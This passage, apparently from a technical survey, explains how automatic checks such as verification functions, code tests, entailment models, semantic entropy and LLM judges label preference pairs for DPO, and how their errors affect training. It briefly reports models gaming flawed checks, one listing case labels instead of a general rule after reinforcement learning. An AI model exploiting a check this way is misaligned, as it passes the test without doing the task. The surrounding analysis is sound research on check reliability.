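$$P(\text{chosen is good}) = \frac{p(1-g)}{p(1-g) + (1-p)f}, \qquad P(\text{rejected is bad}) = \frac{(1-p)(1-f)}{(1-p)(1-f) + pg}$$

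The table uses a false-positive rate of 5% and a false-negative rate of 10%.

| Responses that meet the constraint | Chosen is good | Rejected is bad | Both labels right | Labels reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49% | 99% | 48% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 82% | 97% | 80% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 95% | 90% | 86% | 0.5% |
| 90% | 99% | 51% | 51% | 0.3% |

Very few pairs have the worse response marked as preferred. In most faulty pairs, both responses are good or both are bad, and the label reflects only the checking error. On hard prompts, faulty pairs come from false positives, because bad responses greatly outnumber good ones and those accepted by mistake make up a larger share of the accepted responses. On easy prompts, they come from false negatives, which are good responses rejected by mistake.

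This calculation assumes that errors are random. A faulty function makes the same mistake every time, so it can spoil all the pairs for a prompt, and a model can learn the mistake. Gupta and Joshi describe a model that began answering in Chinese because the check wrongly rejected answers in English. That happened in reinforcement learning, but the same check would just as consistently mark Chinese answers as preferred when labelling pairs.

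### How AutoIF checks its own checks

A person can read the 23 verification functions that Kim and colleagues needed, but not thousands. *Self-Play with Execution Feedback* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) presents AutoIF, a method in which a language model, called the supervisor, both writes and checks the functions.

AutoIF starts from 36 handwritten instructions with one constraint each, such as "Use no words containing the letter 'E'". The supervisor is prompted to write similar ones, limited to format and to rules that Python code can easily test. For each instruction, it then writes several verification functions and several test cases. Each test case pairs a sample response with the verdict a correct function should return.

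Neither the functions nor the test cases are reliable, so AutoIF checks them against each other. It discards functions that don't compile. It keeps a test case only if more than half of the functions return the expected result on it, and a function only if it returns the expected result on more than half of the test cases. It then removes any instruction left without a function or a test case.

The next check, back-translation, looks for functions that test the wrong thing. The supervisor reads each function and describes in ordinary language the instruction it enforces. A small model trained to recognise whether one sentence follows from another compares this description with the original instruction. AutoIF drops the instruction and its function if the two texts contradict, which happens about 15% of the time.

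AutoIF then attaches each surviving instruction to 16 real user requests from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, and generates eight responses to each combination. Some combinations make no sense, such as a request for a news article with a limit of two words. The supervisor therefore rates how well each response answers the request, on a scale up to 10, and AutoIF drops responses that score below 8.

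The surviving functions label the preference pairs. A chosen response must pass more than half of the functions for its instruction, and a rejected response must pass none. With three functions, a response that passes only one goes unused. AutoIF also builds pairs from the test cases, since these are sample responses too. The process is wasteful. Qwen2 72B generated 123,000 samples to produce 4,000 pairs, and GPT-4 generated 210,000 to produce 15,000.

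Comparing functions with tests removes accidental errors, but it can't remove errors that most of the functions share. If the supervisor misreads an instruction in three functions out of five, the correct test cases fail the majority rule and the wrong ones are kept. Small errors also get through. For example, if the instruction is "use fewer than 20 words", a function that allows exactly 20 is kept when only one of three test cases has exactly 20 words, because the function is right on the other two.

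Back-translation can also miss functions that check only part of an instruction. A function for a limerick might count five lines and ignore the rhymes. Its back-translation, "write five lines", follows from the original instruction and so does not contradict it.

The examples that Dong and colleagues print show that some faulty functions survive. One function is meant to check that a five-line verse rhymes AABBA, but it compares the last character of each line instead of the sound, and it tests for AAABB. The accompanying poem about decision trees passes because its first three lines end in commas and its last two in full stops. Another instruction requires each word to have a higher Scrabble score than the one before. The words of the printed response, "Sky Rain Wind Storm", score 10, 4, 8 and 7. The response fails the function printed beside it, so presumably it passed most of the instruction's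 other functions.

*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) uses a more direct check, in which an LLM is given a prompt with its verification code and asked whether the two match. GPT-5-mini flagged 898 of 900 test cases with planted errors. The researchers tuned the check to flag anything doubtful, and this figure doesn't show how many sound test cases it would discard. The check would suit pipelines such as Kim and colleagues', where a model rewrites constraints as prose and may omit one.

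### What AutoIF does for small and large models

Dong and colleagues trained two small students, first with SFT on passing responses and then with DPO. In offline DPO, the pairs come from the supervisor's data and stay fixed. In online DPO, the student generates new responses during training, the verification functions score them, and the best and worst are paired. The table gives the percentage of IFEval prompts for which a student met every constraint, and its average score on FollowBench, a benchmark that includes constraints that code can't test and uses GPT-4 as a judge.

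| Student and supervisor | Benchmark | Before | SFT | SFT, then offline DPO | SFT, then online DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B, Qwen2 72B | IFEval | 43.6 | 44.5 | 44.7 | 46.6 |
| | FollowBench | 52.3 | 53.3 | 54.0 | 56.6 |
| Qwen2 7B, GPT-4 | IFEval | 43.6 | 52.9 | 59.3 | 59.5 |
| | FollowBench | 52.3 | 55.1 | 54.4 | 55.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B | IFEval | 26.1 | 40.3 | 41.6 | 43.1 |
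| | FollowBench | 11.6 | 43.5 | 49.2 | 49.9 |

Online DPO scored higher than offline DPO in every row, though often by less than a point. The choice of supervisor made a much larger difference on IFEval. Offline DPO added 6.4 points to SFT with GPT-4's data but almost nothing with Qwen2 72B's. GPT-4 was the best of the three supervisors at coding, and Dong and colleagues suggest that this matters because the supervisor has to write the checks. But GPT-4 also wrote the training responses and produced more than three times as many pairs as Qwen2 72B, so better checks may explain only part of the gain.

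Training on the same GPT-4 pairs gave a slightly lower FollowBench score than SFT alone, so getting better at constraints that code can test does not always carry over to other kinds. It did carry over when Qwen2 72B was the supervisor, and FollowBench rose more than IFEval.

Llama 3 8B made large jumps partly because it was a base model, not yet trained to answer requests. SFT on ordinary ShareGPT conversations alone raised its FollowBench score from 11.6 to 38.1. The IFEval figures in the table use loose scoring, which allows faults such as an extra opening line. Under strict scoring, Llama reached 28.7 after SFT, 27.9 after offline DPO and 28.8 after online DPO, so the preference pairs brought no clear benefit.

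The models with about 70 billion parameters trained on data they had generated themselves. Online DPO raised Qwen2 72B from 80.4 to 82.3 on IFEval and from 62.9 to 67.5 on FollowBench. SFT alone raised Llama 3 70B from 83.8 to 85.6 on IFEval and from 60.9 to 66.5 on FollowBench, so its gains don't show that preference pairs help. Both models started far above the small students and had less room to improve on IFEval.

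Dong and colleagues measured the value of the quality checks by repeating the online DPO run without them, for Qwen2 7B with Qwen2 72B as the supervisor. The full method had gained 3.0 points on IFEval over the untrained model.

| Check removed | IFEval | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|
| Back-translation | −0.8 | −0.7 |
| Rating of how well responses fit the request | −1.4 | −1.3 |
| Comparison of functions with test cases | −1.6 | −1.5 |
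| All of them | −2.2 | −2.6 |

Removing all the checks eliminates most of the gain. The individual differences are small, since 0.8 points is about four IFEval prompts, but the order is the same on both benchmarks. Comparing functions with test cases helps most and requires little more than running code.

The threshold of one half is probably too low. As the researchers raised the pass rate required of the functions, IFEval scores after SFT kept improving even though the dataset shrank. For responses, the best threshold was 80%, and requiring 100% made results worse because too little data remained.

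### A stricter test for each constraint

Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) test the functions more strictly in *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following*. A large model, DeepSeek V3.1, splits each instruction into single constraints and writes a function for each. The function must run and be right on more than 80% of six test cases, so at least five, or the model rewrites it. A response counts as good only if it passes every function, which is the all-or-nothing score from above. The function that allows exactly 20 words could still pass if only one of the six test cases had 20 words, so the tests should include several cases near the limit.

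To measure the benefit, Li and colleagues compared three kinds of check with IFEval's official verdicts on one model's responses to 108 of the benchmark's instructions. They then trained Qwen2.5 7B on preference pairs labelled by each kind of check.

| Check | Good responses rejected | Bad responses accepted | IFEval score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| One function per constraint | 15 of 81 | 0 of 27 | 85.4 |
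| One function per instruction | 34 of 81 | 0 of 27 | 84.0 |
| LLM judge | 29 of 81 | 4 of 27 | 80.8 |

Using separate functions more than halved the number of good responses rejected, but the trained model improved by only 1.4 points, or one or two instructions. The LLM judge rejected fewer good responses than the single function but led to a clearly worse model, perhaps because it also accepted four bad ones. Gupta and Joshi report a similar pattern in reinforcement learning, where accepting bad responses does more harm than rejecting good ones. A check that is too strict is probably better than one that is too lenient.

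Li and colleagues use these checks to build preference pairs from prompts that differ in one constraint. DeepSeek changes the constraint so that the new set of valid responses contains the old set, lies within it, partly overlaps it, or shares nothing with it. If the original prompt asks for at most 100 words, a partly overlapping version might ask for 80 to 150. A 50-word response is then chosen over a 120-word response under the original prompt, and under the new prompt the preference is reversed. The student can't learn that short responses are always better, so it has to use the word limits in the prompt.

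With 12,000 training examples per method, DPO on these pairs raised Qwen2.5 7B's IFEval score from 71.2 to 90.7, compared with 74.1 for AutoIF. But these pairs were built from other IFEval prompts, which have the same types of constraint as the test prompts. Pairs built from a different benchmark's prompts give a fairer comparison, and with them the model scored 82.2, still well above AutoIF. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 80.6 to 88.0 and 88.7 with the two sets of prompts, and to 84.3 with AutoIF.

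Online DPO did worse than offline DPO here, unlike in AutoIF. Averaged over four benchmarks, Qwen2.5 7B scored 62.4 after offline DPO on IFEval prompts and 57.5 after online DPO. The offline responses came from DeepSeek and the online ones from the student, so the gap may be due more to the teacher's strength than to whether training was online or offline.

### When a model writes the tests for its own code

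Programming problems from the web often come with tests, but problems written by a model do not. If the same model writes both the solutions and the tests, the same error can appear in both. One of Miao and colleagues' problems asks for 0 if the digits of the smallest number in a list have an odd sum, and 1 otherwise. A model that swaps the two outputs will write a program that returns 1 for an odd sum, and probably a test that expects 1. The wrong program then passes and a correct one fails, so the wrong program becomes the preferred response in the pair.

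*DSTC* (2024), an early method for building pairs from self-written code and tests, addresses this problem. It selects programs and tests together to limit the influence of wrong ones, and joins code and test into a single training response. Its experiments used models with 15 and 33 billion parameters, so they give no direct evidence about small models, which are likely to write worse tests. Stronger models also often write faulty tests. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which an LLM wrote extra tests to repair weak test suites, and 61.9% of them were defective and rejected the known correct solution.

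*CodeDPO* (2024) relies on agreement across a larger sample. For each problem, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 writes 15 programs and 15 tests at a high temperature. A program's score rises when it passes high-scoring tests, and a test's score rises when high-scoring programs pass it. Ten rounds of these updates produce the final ranking. The whole dataset cost about $80. Like AutoIF's comparison of functions and test cases, the ranking works only if the most common reading of the problem is correct. A few tests from an outside source would show whether it is.

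### Responses that pass and are still wrong

A response can meet every formal constraint and still be false. The invoice function accepts any number as the total, and a summary can have the right length, the required keywords and a correct closing line even if its main claim is made up. Unit tests come closer to checking what the user wants, but they cover only the inputs that someone thought to include. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic benchmark in which models had to find a general rule but were checked only on the labels they predicted for particular cases. After reinforcement learning, one model listed labels instead of giving a general rule on up to 74% of the hard tasks.

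Following constraints can conflict with answering correctly. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2025) found that adding constraints to mathematics problems made reasoning models less accurate, and that the models broke constraints more often when they solved the problem. If a filter checks only the format, DPO could therefore push the model towards wrong answers. Suppose that 50% of the responses that meet a format rule are correct, compared with 70% of those that break it. Then 35% of pairs will have a wrong chosen response and a correct rejected one, and only 15% will have the reverse.

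Following instructions can also conflict with staying faithful to a source. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Dancing in Chains*, found that fine-tuning LLaMA 7B on instruction-following data made it less faithful to the text it was given. Training Vicuna, another 7-billion-parameter model, on tasks that require faithfulness made it worse at following instructions. Both experiments predate current models, but the conflict is a reason to check form and content separately and to choose only responses that pass both checks.

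## Filtering out hallucinations automatically

A program can only check a sentence against a known answer, a source text, other responses to the same prompt, or what another model has learned. The simplest checks match strings, and the most flexible use a language model to judge the response. Flexible checks catch more kinds of false statements, but it is harder to predict which responses they will misjudge.

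### Known answers and reference lists

When a question has a short known answer, the program puts the response and the known answer into a standard form, for example by removing capitals and punctuation, and tests whether they are identical. As with mathematics problems, most errors are correct answers that the test rejects, such as "Mary Ann Evans" when the known answer is "George Eliot". *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (Li, Dai and Li, 2026) adds a second test that can accept such answers. If the strings differ, a small model judges whether the known answer implies the response. The program can search a longer response for the known answer, but it then misses any false claims around it.

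A filter can check claims that name things such as laws or published papers against a list, but the result depends heavily on how complete the list is. Ovcharov (2026), in *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle*, used a list compiled from real court decisions to check the laws that four commercial models cited when answering 100 Ukrainian legal questions. With an early version of about 22,000 articles of law, 15% to 21% of the citations seemed to be invented. The figure for the same responses fell to between 0.1% and 1.1% with a version from ten weeks later, which held about 317,000 articles. An official register showed that all 54 citations flagged with the early list were real.

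Preference pairs built with the early list would have taught a model to avoid less common laws. Even a complete list shows only that a law exists, and a response can cite a real law that is irrelevant or no longer in force.

### Names and numbers that must occur in the source

If the prompt contains a source text, a program can extract every name, number and date from the response and search for each one in the source. This catches invented names and altered figures but misses errors in ordinary words. In an example from Ji and colleagues, the source is a record that gives only a hotel's name, Pickwick Hotel, and its price range, "moderate". The search would flag a response that places the hotel in San Diego, but not one that calls its prices high. It would also wrongly flag "two dozen" when the source has "24", or a correct total that the model calculated.

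It also matters where a value appears in the document. The invoice function in the previous section accepted 1250 in place of 1520, and a plain search would make the same mistake if 1250 appeared anywhere on the invoice. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (Răduță, Velicu and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter check. A value gets 0.4 points for appearing beside the right label, such as "Total Due", 0.3 for appearing anywhere in the document, and 0.15 each for a valid format and a plausible size. A separate test adds up the line items. In the paper's example, a total with two digits swapped scores 0.3 instead of 1.

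The researchers, who work for a company that sells AI software, tested a simplified version on RAGTruth, a set of model responses in which people have marked the hallucinations. The test used 2,700 responses, split equally among three tasks.

| Task | Hallucinated responses caught | Flagged responses that did hallucinate |
|---|---|---|
| Text from structured records | 95% | 65% |
| Summaries | 48% | 27% |
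| Question answering | 91% | 21% |

Across all three tasks, the check caught 84% of the hallucinated responses, but the published figures imply that it also flagged about 64% of the clean ones. Most of the responses it put on the rejected side would therefore have been clean.

AUROC measures how well a check's scores would order a pair. It is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated response gets a worse score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. The matching check reached 0.64, and 0.67 on text from structured records. Two LLM judges each reached about 0.84. Averaging a judge's score with the matching score was no better than using the judge alone. Matching takes little compute and suits forms and invoices, but on free text it is too weak to label pairs by itself.

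Descriptions of images can be checked in a similar way, against the objects in the picture instead of a source text. *HII-DPO* (2026) uses a dictionary of synonyms to find words for objects in a model's responses. It then pairs responses that begin identically and diverge at one sentence. That sentence is accurate in the chosen response, while in the rejected one it mentions an object missing from the image. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) scores responses by how many of the objects they mention are invented. It discards pairs with indistinguishable scores because their labels would be random.

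### Missing fields and entailment

An accurate description can still omit a fact the customer needs. When the source is a record, a program can require each field's value, or a listed synonym, to appear in the text. This catches omissions but doesn't detect information that isn't in the record.

*Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference* (Dušek and Kasner, 2020) compared two hand-written scripts of this kind on restaurant descriptions. One checked only for the required facts, and the other also checked for facts that didn't belong. Both were right at least 99.5% of the time on the output of an older text generator, but only 77% and 89% of the time on descriptions written by people. Text from a current language model is probably closer in variety to the human descriptions, so keyword lists need testing on the model's own output.

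Dušek and Kasner's own method replaces the keywords with an entailment model, the kind of classifier that AutoIF uses to compare instructions. It estimates whether one text, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. The check has three steps:

1. A template turns each field into a sentence, such as "Blue Spice is a pub".
2. To find omissions, the program uses the generated text as the premise and tests each field's sentence as a hypothesis. If the text does not imply a sentence, that fact is missing.
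3. To find hallucinations, the program joins all the fields' sentences into one premise and tests the generated text as the hypothesis. If the record does not imply the text, the text contains something extra or wrong.

The record in their example contains two facts about Blue Spice: it is a pub, and it is by the river. The generated text invites readers to bring their children to Blue Spice in the riverside area. The second step detects that the text omits the fact that Blue Spice is a pub, and the third detects that nothing in the record supports the mention of children.

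On the restaurant data, the entailment model agreed with one of the scripts on 93% of texts. On WebNLG, which covers a wider range of subjects, it agreed with human ratings on a little over 75%. These figures probably understate its accuracy, because when the researchers re-examined 100 disagreements from each dataset, they judged the model correct in 45 of the restaurant cases and 42 of the WebNLG cases. Its typical mistake is to reject a reasonable paraphrase, such as "cheap" for a price range of less than £20 or "adult-only" for a restaurant listed as not family-friendly.

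Replacing the eight restaurant templates with a single all-purpose one ("The price range of Blue Spice is...") also reduced the share of flagged texts that were really faulty, from 91% to 77%. These short texts were supposed to mention every fact. A summary deliberately leaves facts out, so only the third step applies to it, and failing that step does not show which phrase caused the failure.

### Three descriptions of one hotel

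Writing hotel descriptions is a real job for small models. In *Large Language Models in the Travel Domain* (2025), researchers had a fine-tuned Mistral 7B write 20 of them from supplied facts, and two of the researchers checked each feature against the source by hand. The following invented example shows how a program could do this checking. The model receives this record and an instruction to describe the hotel in two sentences, using only these facts:

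| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Name | Hotel Alder |
| City | Bruges |
| Rooms | 24 |
| Parking spaces | 12 |
| Breakfast | free |
| Pets | no |

It generates three candidates:

- **A:** Hotel Alder in Bruges has 24 rooms and 12 parking spaces. Breakfast is free, but guests cannot bring pets.
- **B:** Hotel Alder in Bruges has 12 rooms and 24 parking spaces. Breakfast is free, but guests cannot bring pets.
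- **C:** Hotel Alder, a short walk from the Belfry in Bruges, has 24 rooms and 12 parking spaces. Breakfast is free.

There is no single correct description, so the program can't use exact matching. The table shows the other checks and the verdicts a good entailment model should return.

| Check | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every name and number occurs in the record | pass | pass | fail: "Belfry" |
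| The text mentions every field | pass | pass | fail: pets |
| The text implies every field | pass | fail: rooms, parking | fail: pets |
| The record implies the text | pass | fail: contradiction | fail: no support for the Belfry |
| **Verdict** | **pass** | **fail** | **fail** |

The first sentence of B is false, although it contains exactly the same words as the first sentence of A. It passes both string checks because they test only which values appear, not what each value refers to. C has an extrinsic hallucination. Bruges has a belfry, and the hotel might be near it, but that is not in the record.

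Only A passes, so it becomes the chosen response. Either of the others could be the rejected one. With B, the pair is:

- **Prompt:** the record and the instruction
- **Chosen:** A, with 24 rooms and 12 parking spaces
- **Rejected:** B, with 12 rooms and 24 parking spaces

The two responses differ only in the order of two numbers, so the pair doesn't train the model to prefer a particular style or length. A pair with C would also train the model to mention pets and leave out the Belfry. If the program had used only the string checks, A and B would both have passed, and picking between them at random would have made the false description the chosen response half the time.

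The same checks can reject good descriptions. If A had contained "two dozen rooms", it would have failed the number search, and "please leave your dog at home" would have failed a keyword search for "pets". The developer can add synonyms to the lists, or use the string checks only to flag descriptions for the entailment model to check.

### Grounding scores for longer texts

A page-long answer contains dozens of claims, so an all-or-nothing entailment test would reject nearly all such answers. Grounding scores instead measure how well the source supports the text as a whole. *CHI* (2026) describes several such scores. FActScore splits a biography into single facts and checks each against Wikipedia. AlignScore uses one model trained on 4.7 million examples, mostly entailment examples. MiniCheck trains smaller models to roughly match GPT-4 at fact-checking, and developers can also use its scores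 to order training pairs by difficulty.

*CHI* points out that a single score does not show the type of error. A summary with three wrong names can score the same as one with three wrong numbers, although a number search would have found the wrong numbers with almost no compute.

Long responses are also harder to filter than short ones. If the threshold is 90% of claims supported, a response with 20 claims can pass with two unsupported ones. Requiring support for every claim prevents this, but then one mistake by the scorer can reject a faithful response. If the scorer wrongly flags 2% of supported claims, independently of each other, a completely faithful response with 20 claims has a 33% chance of failing.

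### Agreement between samples

Without a source or a known answer, a program can ask the model the same question several times. A model that knows the answer tends to repeat it, and a model that is guessing tends to vary. Semantic entropy measures this variation. The program puts two answers in the same group if an entailment model finds that each implies the other, so "Ottawa" and "It's Ottawa" belong together. If a share $p_j$ of the answers falls in group $j$, the semantic entropy is

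$$\mathrm{SE} = -\sum_j p_j \log_2 p_j$$

Ten answers with the same meaning give an entropy of 0. If seven share one meaning and three share another, the entropy is 0.88, and ten answers with different meanings give 3.32. High entropy suggests a hallucination.

The method misses errors that the model makes consistently. Li, Dai and Li found that when Llama 3 8B answered questions from the SQuAD dataset ten times each, it gave the same wrong answer all ten times for about 12% of hallucinations. The method can also reject correct answers to questions with several good ones, such as "Name a river in France". Across three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three question sets, the method's AUROC ranged from 0.66 to 0.78. Training the models to vary their wording usually helped, because wrong answers then varied in meaning as well. For Qwen2.5 7B, the best AUROC on one question set rose from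 0.73 to 0.84.

Yeo, Ferdinan and colleagues (2024), in *Self-training Large Language Models through Knowledge Detection*, used agreement to build preference pairs, and combined it with a source document. GPT-3.5 wrote 5,780 questions about Wikipedia articles. For each question, the student model, which had already gone through SFT, answered in three ways: once by greedy decoding with the relevant passage in the prompt ($y^*$), ten times by random sampling with the passage, and ten times by random sampling without it. A small entailment model then estimated the probability $C$ that two answers contradict each other, and the researchers averaged it over each set of ten:

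$$S_L = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} C(y^*, y_i^{\text{with}}), \qquad S_K = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} C(y^*, y_i^{\text{without}})$$

Consistency filtering drops a question if $S_L$ is above 0.5, because the model then contradicts itself even when given the passage. Knowledge filtering drops a question if $S_K$ is below 0.5, because the model can then answer without the passage and has little to learn. For the remaining questions, $y^*$ becomes the chosen response, and the rejected response is the answer generated without the passage that most contradicts $y^*$. DPO then trains the model on these pairs without showing it the passage.

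The table compares the results with the model after SFT. GPT-4 judged which answers to 200 new questions were more truthful. The wins and losses exclude ties. The last three columns give average accuracy on five general benchmarks.

| Model | Pairs kept | Wins | Losses | Benchmarks: SFT only | DPO on all pairs | DPO on filtered pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 4,172 | 54% | 16% | 41.9 | 39.9 | 42.1 |
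| Llama 2 7B | 2,379 | 40% | 10% | 53.1 | 50.9 | 53.3 |

Training on all the pairs lowered both models' benchmark scores by about two points, and filtering prevented this drop. Filtering also produced more truthful answers than training on all the pairs, except in a 13-billion-parameter model trained with the same settings. Larger models could already answer more questions, and the knowledge filter removed more of their pairs.

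Consistency alone was much less useful than the passage. Yeo and colleagues repeated the experiment without the passage, using the most consistent answer as the chosen response and the least consistent as the rejected one. Llama 2 7B won 25% of comparisons and lost 23%, which is hardly an improvement. TinyLlama did somewhat better, winning 35% and losing 23%.

### LLM judges with a threshold

An LLM judge can read the source and response together and handle paraphrase, arithmetic and long sentences. CuratorKIT, an open-source library by Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues (2026), builds such a judge into a data pipeline. The judge checks for factual errors, unsupported claims, contradictions, and signs that the response draws on the model's memory instead of the source. It lists the supported and unsupported claims and gives a grounding score from 0 to 1. By default, the library rejects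 responses that score below 0.7.

CuratorKIT stores the exact passage from which a model generated each response, so the judge doesn't have to search for it later and perhaps find the wrong one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also recommend using a different model as judge from the one that generated the responses, since models tend to rate their own output too generously.

In each preference pair, CuratorKIT checks only the chosen response for grounding in the source. A second judge, without access to the source, scores both responses for general quality and keeps the pair only if the chosen response meets the quality threshold and the rejected one does not. The rejected response may therefore be dull or incomplete but true. To teach a model not to hallucinate, a developer should run the grounding check on both responses and require the rejected one to fail.

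The same team tested the grounding judge in *Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation* (2026), with a stricter threshold of 0.8. The test data was FaithDial, a set of 3,507 dialogue responses with labels for faithfulness. The study treats recall as the share of faithful responses that pass, and on that reading its figures are:

| Size of judge | Faithful responses that pass | Passing responses that are faithful |
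|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters | 80% | 36% |
| 27 billion | 64% | 55% |
| 35 billion | 64% | 59% |

Even with the largest judge, about four in ten responses that passed were unfaithful, so a default threshold doesn't guarantee clean data. The general quality judge couldn't replace the faithfulness judges, because it passed only 14% to 45% of the faithful responses.

The researchers also had models write deliberately faulty answers. When a 4-billion-parameter model wrote them, the 14-billion-parameter judge caught 82% of those that contradicted the source but only 48% of those that drew on the model's memory. With an 8-billion-parameter writer, the rates were 89% and 77%, again lower for answers from memory because plausible additions are harder to spot than contradictions. With a 1.7-billion-parameter writer, the judge caught only about 20% of each kind, perhaps because such a small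 model often failed to produce the requested error.

Instead of discarding a failed answer, CuratorKIT can regenerate it at a different temperature or with a stricter prompt. In this study, regeneration raised the number of accepted answers from 14,047 to 19,940.

Filtering only slightly improved the model trained on the filtered data, though the training used SFT rather than DPO. When the 1.7-billion-parameter model generated the data, filtering raised a 4-billion-parameter student's overlap with reference answers (ROUGE-L) from 0.523 to 0.539. When the two larger models generated it, the gain was 0.003, which may be noise.

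A factuality label can also correct existing pairs. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) starts from preference data in which a hallucinated response may have been chosen for its style. It uses a true-or-false label for each response to find these pairs and swaps their chosen and rejected responses before training.

### How many pairs the filter gets right

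The previous section's calculation for faulty checks also applies to hallucination filters. Suppose a model writes 1,000 outputs, 300 of which contain hallucinations. The filter catches 80% of these and wrongly rejects 10% of the clean ones.

| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 630 | 70 | 700 |
| Hallucinated | 60 | 240 | 300 |
| Total | 690 | 310 | 1,000 |

About 9% of the passing outputs still hallucinate, and 23% of the failing ones are clean. If the pipeline pairs a random passing output with a random failing one, then

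$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{630}{690}\times\frac{240}{310} \approx 0.71, \qquad P(\text{reversed}) = \frac{60}{690}\times\frac{70}{310} \approx 0.02$$

In the other 27% of pairs, the two outputs are tied. Three quarters of these ties consist of two clean outputs, and the rest of two hallucinated ones. Ties between clean outputs can harm training. *Style-Debiased DPO* (Yamamoto and Kawahara, 2026) found that ordinary DPO did not improve accuracy when about two thirds of the rejected responses were factually correct.

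Here, failing fewer good outputs helps more than catching more hallucinations. Halving the share of good outputs that the filter wrongly fails, from 10% to 5%, raises the share of correct pairs to 80%. Halving the share of hallucinations it misses, from 20% to 10%, raises the share of correct pairs to 76%. Catching more hallucinations would help more if most outputs contained them, as on the hard prompts in the previous section.

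A second check that has the same error rates as the first and makes its mistakes independently can help or hurt, depending on how the pipeline combines the two verdicts.

| Chosen response | Rejected response | Correct pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the one check | Fails the one check | 71% |
| Passes both | Fails at least one | 67% |
| Passes both | Fails both | 94% |

Rejecting every output that either check flags makes the chosen side cleaner but puts more clean outputs on the rejected side. It is better to discard outputs on which the checks disagree, which still leaves 579 for the chosen side and 199 for the rejected side. Real checks make some of the same mistakes, so the improvement would be smaller, particularly if both are language models. A number search and an LLM judge are more likely to make different mistakes.

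This arithmetic requires the error rates, and the only way to get them is to have a person read a sample of both passing and failing outputs. If the person finds 9 hallucinations in 100 passing outputs, the true rate is probably between 5% and 16%.

### Slovene translation from start to finish

Vajda, Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja (2025), in *Improving LLMs for Machine Translation Using Synthetic Preference Data*, applied the whole pipeline to their 9-billion-parameter model, GaMS-9B-Instruct, with no human labels. They wanted to translate large amounts of English text into Slovene. The model translated well but sometimes replied in the wrong language or stopped partway through a document.

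The researchers had GaMS and another 9-billion-parameter model, EuroLLM, translate the same Wikipedia and news articles. Four rules then turned the translations into pairs:

- **Wrong language (22% of the final pairs).** A small language classifier finds one translation in Slovene and one in another language. The Slovene one becomes the chosen response.
- **Truncation (3%).** Both translations are in Slovene, but one has less than half as many characters as the original. The complete one becomes the chosen response.
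- **Unwanted opening (20%).** The program takes a clean translation as the chosen response and adds a label such as "Slovene translation:" to make the rejected one.
- **Quality score (55%).** If neither translation has an obvious fault, a COMET model, which estimates translation quality from the source and the translation, scores both. The higher-scoring one becomes the chosen response, but only if the gap is more than 0.05.

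The rules reduced about 107,000 pairs of translations to about 35,000 preference pairs. Most of the discarded pairs had no clear winner. Generating the data took about 12 GPU-hours, and the final DPO run, with a beta of 0.1, took about 112 GPU-hours.

The researchers then tested the models on articles not used for training. The first three columns give the share of translations with each error. The COMET scores cover only articles that all three models translated without any of these errors.

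| Model | Wrong language | Truncated | Either error | Average COMET score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GaMS before DPO | 9.5% | 3.5% | 13% | 0.698 |
| EuroLLM | 1% | 0.4% | 1.4% | 0.695 |
| GaMS after DPO | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.735 |

DPO removed about 94% of the obvious errors, and the trained model did better than both models that generated its training data. Truncation fell sharply even though only 3% of the pairs (roughly 1,000) targeted it.

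The rise in COMET score is weaker evidence, because the researchers also used COMET to choose more than half the pairs, and a model can learn to score higher on a metric without translating better. They report no human ratings. None of the rules would reliably detect a fluent translation with a wrong date, though the number search described above could have.

Vajda and colleagues found a much smaller improvement on SloBench, an outside benchmark that compares translations of single sentences with hidden reference translations. The average BLEU score, which measures overlap with the reference on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.277 to 0.281, and EuroLLM still scored higher, at 0.293. The original model rarely switched language or stopped early on short texts, so DPO had fewer errors to remove.

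## Writing errors into correct responses to make the rejected side

Filters put many clean responses on the rejected side, which makes those pairs unreliable. A developer can avoid this by having a language model insert an error into a response that seems correct, then using the original as the chosen response and the altered copy as the rejected one. The developer doesn't need a check to find this error, because the model was told to add it.

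The pair is ordered correctly even if the original already contains a mistake, since the altered copy has the same mistake plus a new one. The label is meaningless only if the edit doesn't make the response worse, and reversed only if the edit accidentally corrects something. If 95% of edits produce a real error, about 95% of pairs are correct, compared with 71% for the filter in the previous section's example. The pipeline also gets a pair from every correct response, so it doesn't have to keep sampling until the student fails.

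### How TrueBrief alters a summary

Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026), in *TrueBrief*, used this method to make small models summarise more faithfully. A reference summary is the chosen response, and three steps turn a copy of it into the rejected one:

1. The software library spaCy extracts the summary's named entities, such as people, places, dates and numbers.
2. A language model receives the list and returns a "close but different value" for each item. The program puts these false values into the summary, which creates intrinsic hallucinations.
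3. Llama 3.1 8B paraphrases one or more sentences, with a prompt that invites it to add relevant details. It sees only the sentence and not the source, so its additions are usually extrinsic hallucinations.

In the third step, light paraphrasing changes one sentence, and heavy paraphrasing changes between half of the sentences and all of them.

For description A of Hotel Alder, the first step might extract "Bruges", "24" and "12". The second might replace them with "Ghent", "26" and "14". The third might change the last sentence to "Breakfast is free and includes local pastries, but guests cannot bring pets." The result has the same structure as the original and nearly the same length, so the model can't distinguish the two by style alone.

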